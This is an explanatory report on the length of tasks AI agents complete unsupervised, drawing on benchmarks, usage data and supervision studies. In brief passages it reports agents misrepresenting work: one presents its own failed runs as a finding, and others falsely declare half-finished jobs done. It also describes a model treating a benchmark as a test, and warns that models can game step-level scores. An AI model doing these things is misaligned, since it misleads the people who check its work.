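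Comparing 50% horizons avoids the longest extrapolations. METR's estimate is a working week, or about 40 hours, while OpenAI's October data imply a little over two hours, a gap of roughly 18 times. Part of the remaining gap comes from how hours are measured, because METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already works on it, and that person needs a quarter of the time, then METR's 40-hour task is a 10-hour task by OpenAI's measure and the gap falls to between four and five times. The factor of four is only an illustration, but it suggests that Naam's 33 is at the top of a wide range. A gap of several times remains after all these corrections, so anyone who plans around the benchmark figure alone will expect too much of agents.

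### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Usage data don't show why agents fall short. To find out, Epoch AI gave agents work from its own staff and graded the results as it would an employee's (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get.

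In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, which were roughly equal. On average, their work met 65% of the items on Epoch's rubric, which lists the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task, and no model reliably reached that score. The researchers say they would have rejected the work on every one of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

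A rubric score measures the share of requirements an agent meets, so it can be much higher than the share of tasks the agent completes in full. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. A person would have to find and fix something in the other 64% of cases. Using the agent may still save time overall, but someone has to keep checking its work.

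Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It mistakenly set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but its chart was too cluttered to communicate much, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple.

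An automatic test could easily miss both errors, because the experiment ran and produced numbers, and the chart presumably contained the data. To find them, a reviewer had to check whether the report interpreted the numbers correctly and whether a reader would understand the chart.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including those two, which by then had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Early evidence from InnovationEval, Epoch's test of AI research, suggests that AI cannot yet automate that work either (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

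Epoch's test is well suited to judging whether an organisation can stop checking an agent's work on a particular task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing METR's chart as though it showed that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, and a test like Epoch's addresses that question much more directly. But the test covers 11 tasks at one organisation, with one attempt at each, so it can't distinguish between models of similar ability. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks as agents master them, the average score could stay near 65% for a long time while agents take over more of the work.

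### Why real work is harder

A benchmark task has to contain everything needed to complete it, but in an office much of the necessary information is in colleagues' heads or in old discussions that nobody thought to mention. Epoch's new-hire conditions supplied some of this context. But Epoch's agents had one attempt and no help, whereas a new employee can ask colleagues questions and will know more after a month.

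Goals are also less clear. Success is easy to define when the task is to make a script run faster, but when the task is to design an informative experiment, whoever does the work must mostly decide what counts as success. People who assign such tasks often discover what they wanted only when they see the first attempt. This may explain some of the interventions in OpenAI's data. If so, better models can reduce these interventions only so far, because the person has not yet decided what to ask for.

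METR has begun to test judgment more directly. The weaker results in the November update from Kinniment and colleagues come from judgment tasks, which include designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check the answers to either task, so they have to be graded against someone's opinion. This makes the results noisier than METR's coding scores, but better suited to showing whether skill at programming carries over to deciding what is worth doing.

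Judgment may keep lagging because developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes two skills that an AI researcher needs. The first is predicting whether an improvement in a small experiment will hold up at full scale. A laboratory soon learns the answer, so it can train a model on the results. The second is judging whether the improvement matters or merely raises a score. Feedback on this is slow and easy to game.

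In ronbodkin's model of AI progress, the first skill improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second by half a standard deviation. AI then surpasses the top human experts in February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, this happens in June 2027. Nobody has measured these rates, which are assumptions, but the 20-month difference shows how much a forecast can depend on whether success at checkable tasks spreads to other tasks.

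Low reliability widens the gap further. A person who delegates ten three-hour tasks to an agent with a 46% success rate will get back about five good results, and usually won't know in advance which five. If checking each result takes ten minutes, delegating still saves a lot of time. If it takes two hours, the person will spend 20 hours checking to save about 14 hours of work. At an 80% success rate, the same 20 hours of checking would save 24. An agent that succeeds half the time is therefore useful mainly where checking is quick, which is also where benchmarks are easiest to build. In other work, people may need a success rate of 80% or more before they gain anything by delegating.

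### Holding the task constant

OpenAI's and Google's figures could reflect better agents, a different choice of tasks, or both. An experiment can isolate the effect of better agents by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model extra training. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

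This is strong evidence that the newer model helped more on this task, because the choice of task can't explain the result. But the pilot covered only one task, measured by how long it took, and people worked alongside the AI throughout. It shows how much a better model speeds up a person, but doesn't test how long an agent can work unsupervised.

In an earlier METR experiment, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete their ordinary work when they used AI tools. The leading models at the time already had a 50% horizon of around an hour on METR's benchmark, so doing well on test problems did not guarantee that AI would help developers on projects they knew well.

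METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether this had changed, but could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who expected the greatest benefit were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

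## What made longer unsupervised work possible?

Agents still fall short on real work, but since 2023 the software tasks they can finish alone have grown from ones that take a person a few minutes to ones that take about a working week. The way errors compound over many steps explains part of this growth. If each step of a task has the same probability p of success and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, which falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

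| Success rate per step | Steps until the chance of success falls to 80% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task it can complete ten times longer, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that halving the error rate is enough to double that length. The tasks agents can complete can therefore grow exponentially longer while step accuracy improves by less and less.

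Sinha and colleagues also tested how long, in practice, models could keep going without a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. For a model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would take 69 turns.

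The models became less accurate over the course of the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in the record. Errors probably lead to more errors because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and they also found signs of it in more realistic agent benchmarks.

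### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's first set of results. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

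Ord's model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio between them was about a quarter, while the model predicts about a third. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better than the model predicts on very long tasks. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which under the model implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was more than 20%.

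In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)ᵏ. The half-life model is the special case where k is 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

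| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Half-life model (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. This means that the tasks they can complete with high reliability are shorter than the model predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about two minutes. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer, so Ord considers these figures very uncertain.

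*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten. The overall success rate is then 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 72% success rate at one hour would fall to less than 4% at ten. The failure rate seems to decline, though it is constant within every task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

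Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, most of the leading models appeared to fail at a higher rate as a task went on. But the effect disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments show that this can be false.

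In one of them, Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of 24 small calculations, and then the same chain extended to 48. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse on the shared steps when Zhao doubled the length. These were small models doing arithmetic rather than agents doing projects, but the results show that p in the simple formula can fall merely because the job is bigger, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

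### Repairing mistakes

The formula's most unrealistic assumption is that one error ruins the whole task. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs and identified 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents repaired without help. In a typical case, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the search.

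On desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was about as large on the tasks where both made errors, so it isn't explained by Sonnet 4.5 making its errors on easier tasks. In the simple formula, repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, its chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps. With the same error rate, it would take about 127 steps at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repair rate and about 203 at Sonnet 4.5's.

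Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks, but the longest took 78. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. Some of that difference must reflect task difficulty, since easy tasks make both repair and completion more likely. Still, one unrepaired error can be enough to make a task fail, as the formula assumes.

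METR saw a similar change between generations of models. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, because o1 had solved more of the easy ones.

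### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Coding suits this method because tests can do the scoring. A model trained to imitate finished code sees few examples of someone making a mistake and recovering. When it practises whole jobs through reinforcement learning, it makes its own mistakes and gets a better score if it corrects them.

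The method also allows training on tasks that would be too expensive for people to demonstrate. Its weakness is credit assignment. If an agent takes 300 actions and the tests then fail, the score doesn't show which action caused the failure. *ReflectPO* (2026) proposes comparing what happens when an agent continues in different ways from the same point, and looking for places it keeps revisiting. Both can show where a run went wrong, and training can then reward the agent for noticing the mistake and changing course.

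Many observers credit reinforcement learning with the acceleration that began in 2024, and the timing fits, since developers greatly expanded this kind of training over the same period. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, estimates that two years at the faster rate leave time horizons roughly ten times longer than the old trend would have. But better scaffolds and more computation per task also contributed to that tenfold difference.

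In a more direct comparison, Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. A simpler possible explanation is that their earlier reasoning is deleted from the record and they work out each turn afresh.

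### More computation per task

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the model can store intermediate results and use them later. Sinha and colleagues tested the benefit by asking models to add up as many dictionary values as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add more than 100. Of the models available in 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

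This is the largest gain anyone has measured for a single cause, though on an artificial task. It also depends partly on reinforcement learning, which is how R1 learned to use the extra tokens well. Running a model many times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly, so the gain came from letting the model work longer in one continuous attempt.

### Context and memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three properties that researchers often confuse. Long context means a model can take in a lot of text at once. A long horizon means a task needs many steps. Long-term memory means information from one step or session is still available much later. An agent with a large context window may still start every session with no memory of the last, and an agent with a small window can finish a long job if its scaffold keeps good notes.

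Longer context windows let an agent work for longer before the scaffold has to summarise earlier material. A coding agent can also keep a file that lists finished and unfinished work and the reasons for its main decisions, and reread the file after each summary. A new session can use the same file to continue the job.

An agent's memory would need to be selective even if it could keep everything. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the record reduced self-conditioning, and Zhao's results suggest that even modest amounts of extra input can hurt performance. It is unclear how much good memory extends the length of task an agent can finish. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, but they list separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the field's main unsolved problems.

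### Scaffolds and subagents

A scaffold can make errors easier to undo. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that regularly saves both the agent's context and the state of the files or programs it is working on. When a run goes wrong, the agent returns to an earlier point with some information about what failed. The context and files must be restored together, because restoring only the files would leave the agent with a context that no longer matched them, and restoring only the context would leave the damage to the files. In tests on several models and scaffolds, this method raised the share of tasks completed and the progress made on unfinished ones.

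Scaffolds can also alert a person only to the errors an agent is unlikely to fix. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would repair it. The program identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left unrepaired and 64% of those that Sonnet 4.5 left. This could let a person ignore most errors, though the researchers tested only the predictions and not the effect of stepping in.

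Another approach is to split the work. A main agent divides a job into parts and gives each to a subagent, usually another copy of the same model with an empty context. The subagent returns a short result, so the main agent doesn't have to read the thousands of lines that produced it. Zhao's experiment shows why this could help. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct answer to step 24, its error rate fell to about the level of a fresh 24-step task. But in real work somebody has to make sure that the starting point is correct, because a subagent that starts from a mistake will build on it.

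Subagents can also check one another. *ReflectPO* cites research in which agents were worse at detecting their own errors than errors from outside. If this extends to the work of other agents, a separate reviewer should catch errors that the original agent missed. In the simple formula, a reviewer that catches and fixes half of the remaining errors doubles the length of task the agents can complete. However, copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so the reviewer is likely to miss the same errors as the original agent.

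Companies usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change worked. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop. The first phase lost money and the second went better. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the second phase combined a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional agents with their own roles.

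### How long runs still fail

Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from the goal. When a summary drops an early instruction, the agent can keep working competently towards a slightly different goal, with nothing in its recent context to reveal the change.

Loops were much rarer in o1's failures than in GPT-4's, but Duan and colleagues still list repeated actions that stall progress as an agent error. In their hypothetical example, an agent has enough information to choose between two products but keeps switching between their pages. The agent can end such a loop without help if it eventually uses the information it already has. In an unsupervised run, how much time and money the loop wastes depends on whether the scaffold limits either one.

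False reports of completion can be hard to spot because an unfinished job can look almost finished. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* shows that in November 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a 40% pass rate on a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks, but its runs got 81% of the way to a complete solution on average. A person who glances at such work may well accept it, especially if the agent confidently reports that the job is done.

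Memory can also make errors last. If an agent wrongly notes that a supplier has delivered, it will read the note as fact days later, when the evidence that could correct it is no longer in its context. Zhuang and colleagues point out that errors can also persist in the agent's environment, because an early error changes files or accounts as well as the agent's notes, and later actions can make the error difficult to reverse.

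### A simulated year with a vending machine

Running a vending machine shows these problems well because each part of the job is simple. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had agents order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee in a simulation. They wanted to test a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AI systems could not yet replace remote workers because they lacked long-term coherence. The results supported this. The models of early 2025 could do each small task, but they often performed worse as the run went on.

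Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. If it fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. The agent needs its tools for taking notes and setting reminders because a full run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output.

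In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this test. By September 2026 neither was in the top ten, where the lowest average balance was $7,343 and the highest was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Claude Opus 5, which had made $11,182. Each model had only five or six runs, so small differences in rank mean little.

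According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and to find good prices. The steady tool use suggests that the strongest agents have largely overcome the deterioration seen in 2025. But an agent can stay coherent all year and still follow a mediocre plan, and even the best models are far from running the business well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

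A newer result shows that the score is hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models of November 2026, came only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A low balance can therefore come from poor memory, poor judgment or a belief that none of it is real. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark with several sites, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents fail.

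Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent little. Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the result reflects the difficulty of the task more than how long agents can stay on course.

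### What could run out

Developers can scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computation only while it makes up a small share of their total. A tenfold increase raises the total by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in models' time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to a doubling every seven months. In November 2026, the leading models' horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. That is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but the limit remains unless developers find ways for models to learn more from each attempt.

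Each attempt at a longer task costs more. If an attempt takes two hours and succeeds once in 50 tries, the developer pays for 100 hours of agent work to get one success. Long tasks suitable for training are also scarce. Even METR's January suite had few tasks that take people a full working day, and training needs far more tasks than testing does. Developers can take some from software projects that come with their own tests and others from formal mathematics. Neither source helps much with tasks such as designing a useful experiment or running a shop.

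Feedback is weak for work that a program can't easily score. But David Rein, a METR researcher, argues in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that if the methods developed for coding are general, developers could extend them to other fields fairly easily. There is some sign of this in Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor most in coding, computer use and long knowledge work, since long knowledge work is often hard to check automatically.

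Developers can also score a model's intermediate steps instead of waiting for the final result. Chen and colleagues found researchers doing this in both training and testing. They warn that if both use the same definition of progress, a model can learn to produce steps that score well, and its test scores will rise even if it hasn't become better at the task.

The computation used on a task has no fixed limit, but someone has to pay for it. On the Android benchmark, a full run of 30 tasks by Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 71 hours and cost about $1,575. It passed 40% of them, so each success cost about $131. That is cheap if an engineer would have needed a day to fix the same problem, but not if they would have needed half an hour.

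## How much work is being handed to agents, and why?

Use of AI agents is growing fast but is very uneven. The number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. But fewer than 1% of people who used OpenAI's products through a personal account had used Codex in the previous four weeks, while almost everyone who worked at OpenAI used it every week.

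These figures come from Johnston and colleagues, who compared three groups: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the messages. Automated classifiers labelled the requests, and the researchers analysed the totals. The table shows the results for the weeks before 11 June 2026. (A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring job.)

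| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Share of output tokens from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The second row gives Codex's share of all the text that each group generated with ChatGPT and Codex. This share overstates how widespread agents are, because an agent generates tokens at every step of a job. Among personal accounts, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. The split between the two products also doesn't cleanly separate agent work from conversation, since about a fifth of ChatGPT's replies involved a tool and some Codex sessions were just conversation.

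A few heavy users account for much of the total. Among engineers in outside organisations, 88.3% of all tokens came from Codex, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it. For lawyers, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

### Longer tasks and more agents at once

To measure how much work people delegate in one request, Johnston and colleagues took a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate how long each Codex request from these users would take an experienced person without AI. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

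Part of this increase could come from people using Codex more often. Suppose one request in 100 is for a full day's work. A user who makes two requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that long, and a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance, even though both make the same mix of requests. The figures also measure the work people requested, which Codex didn't always deliver.

The time estimates are rough. When the researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 programming contest problems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. It can therefore distinguish long problems from short ones, but contest problems are much shorter than a day's work, so the test provides little evidence of its accuracy around the eight-hour threshold.

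Each week, more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point. At OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more. Even there, constant use was unusual. On 11 June, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours.

OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. The company was running training sessions at the time, and its staff had no usage limits. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways everywhere. The large differences in use suggest that access to files, training and arrangements for reviewing work matter too.

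### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers are probably the heaviest users for whom figures are public. OpenAI calculated that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total days than humans. By the company's November update, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, as The Rundown AI reports, and more than two thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

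An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the August figure means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the count includes subagents and does not mean that an agent did three days of human work in a day. An hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour spent fixing a fault.

Spending has grown even faster. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily usage was close to zero in February, about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. In October it was $2,400. That fits the trend Emberson found in the spending data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, since usage doubled twice in about two months. Udinmwen reports that researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

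These are list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay to use its own models. Spending is also an uncertain measure of how much work agents do. Between August and October, the median researcher's spending quadrupled, while average running time grew by a factor of only 1.8. This may be because typical researchers were catching up with the heaviest users, or because an hour of agent work became more expensive.

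Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents have replaced human help. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main technical support channels, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than the year before.

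Most of the data on agent use come from companies that sell agents. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay on its business, alongside its argument that customers spend more as they find more value. Johnston and most of the other researchers on the Codex study work for OpenAI, and the two outside academics were paid contractors. These ties are no reason to think the numbers are false, but the companies choose which numbers to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them. When METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since September, Anthropic has planned to give several outside organisations access to its internal data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier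 labs* says these organisations will monitor figures like these.

### How closely people supervise

Usage totals don't show how often a person checks the work. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. In Claude Code, the length exceeded by only one in a thousand stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

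Anthropic found that this increase was smooth, with no jumps when it released new models. People seem to have been learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs, in addition to benefiting from better models. Anthropic concluded that the models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter from mid-January, when many new users arrived and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

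Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from beginners. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble.

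That is plausible, but experienced users may still step in less often per action, because a stretch without approvals can contain many more actions than one with them. If stretches averaged five actions for new users and 20 for experienced users, new users interrupting 5% of them would step in once per 100 actions, and experienced users interrupting 9% would step in about once per 220. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the beginning.

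The agent's questions are another form of supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. People were involved less often in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%). Claude classified the actions from limited context, so it could not detect a review that happened later or tell whether some actions were simulated.

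Products differ in how much supervision they allow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. It rates the agents on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, stopping for the user after each set of actions. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and some gave the user no practical way to intervene before the task was finished.

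On business platforms, users often had close control over an agent during setup but very little afterwards. An employee configures the agent, and after that a new email or a change in a database can start it with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents, even though those agents ran autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individually.

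### Why people delegate more

Agents can cost less than people's time, though OpenAI's figures suggest that the hourly difference is smaller than one might expect. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day at list prices and the top tenth used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940 a day. Dividing by 3.1 agent-workdays gives at least $300 per agent-workday, or about $38 an hour. The true average could be several times higher. METR once paid experienced developers $150 an hour, so an agent's hour may not be much cheaper than a person's. The larger saving comes from agents' speed.

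An agent also frees its user to do something else. A programmer who can write only one piece of code at a time can have five agents work on five pieces at once. OpenAI's researchers seem to value this highly. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent to a hypothetical question said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents.

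Approvals reduce both benefits. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to do a job that would take a person an hour. If the user spends 30 seconds approving each action, the approvals take 20 minutes, a third of the time delegation was meant to save. If the user also needs a minute to get back to other work after each approval, the saving is gone. Approving actions in batches, or requiring approval only for risky ones, restores most of the saving.

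Some of the pressure to use agents comes from competition. OpenAI reports that 19% of weekly users at "frontier firms" use skills, compared with 3% at typical firms. This comparison may well make managers worry about falling behind, which would help OpenAI's sales. There is better evidence of rivalry among AI developers. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It is harder to establish how much fear of falling behind drives ordinary companies, because usage data don't show why firms use agents.

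### One reviewer and many agents

A simple example shows why running more agents leads to longer unsupervised intervals. Suppose one person reviews the work of several agents, and each agent pauses while its work is checked. If an agent works for T minutes between checks and a check takes c minutes (say, five), the reviewer can handle up to 1 + T/c agents before they start to queue.

| Work between checks | Agents one reviewer can keep busy | Agent-hours of work in an eight-hour day |
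|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 8 |
| 25 minutes | 6 | 40 |
| 55 minutes | 12 | 88 |
| 115 minutes | 24 | 184 |

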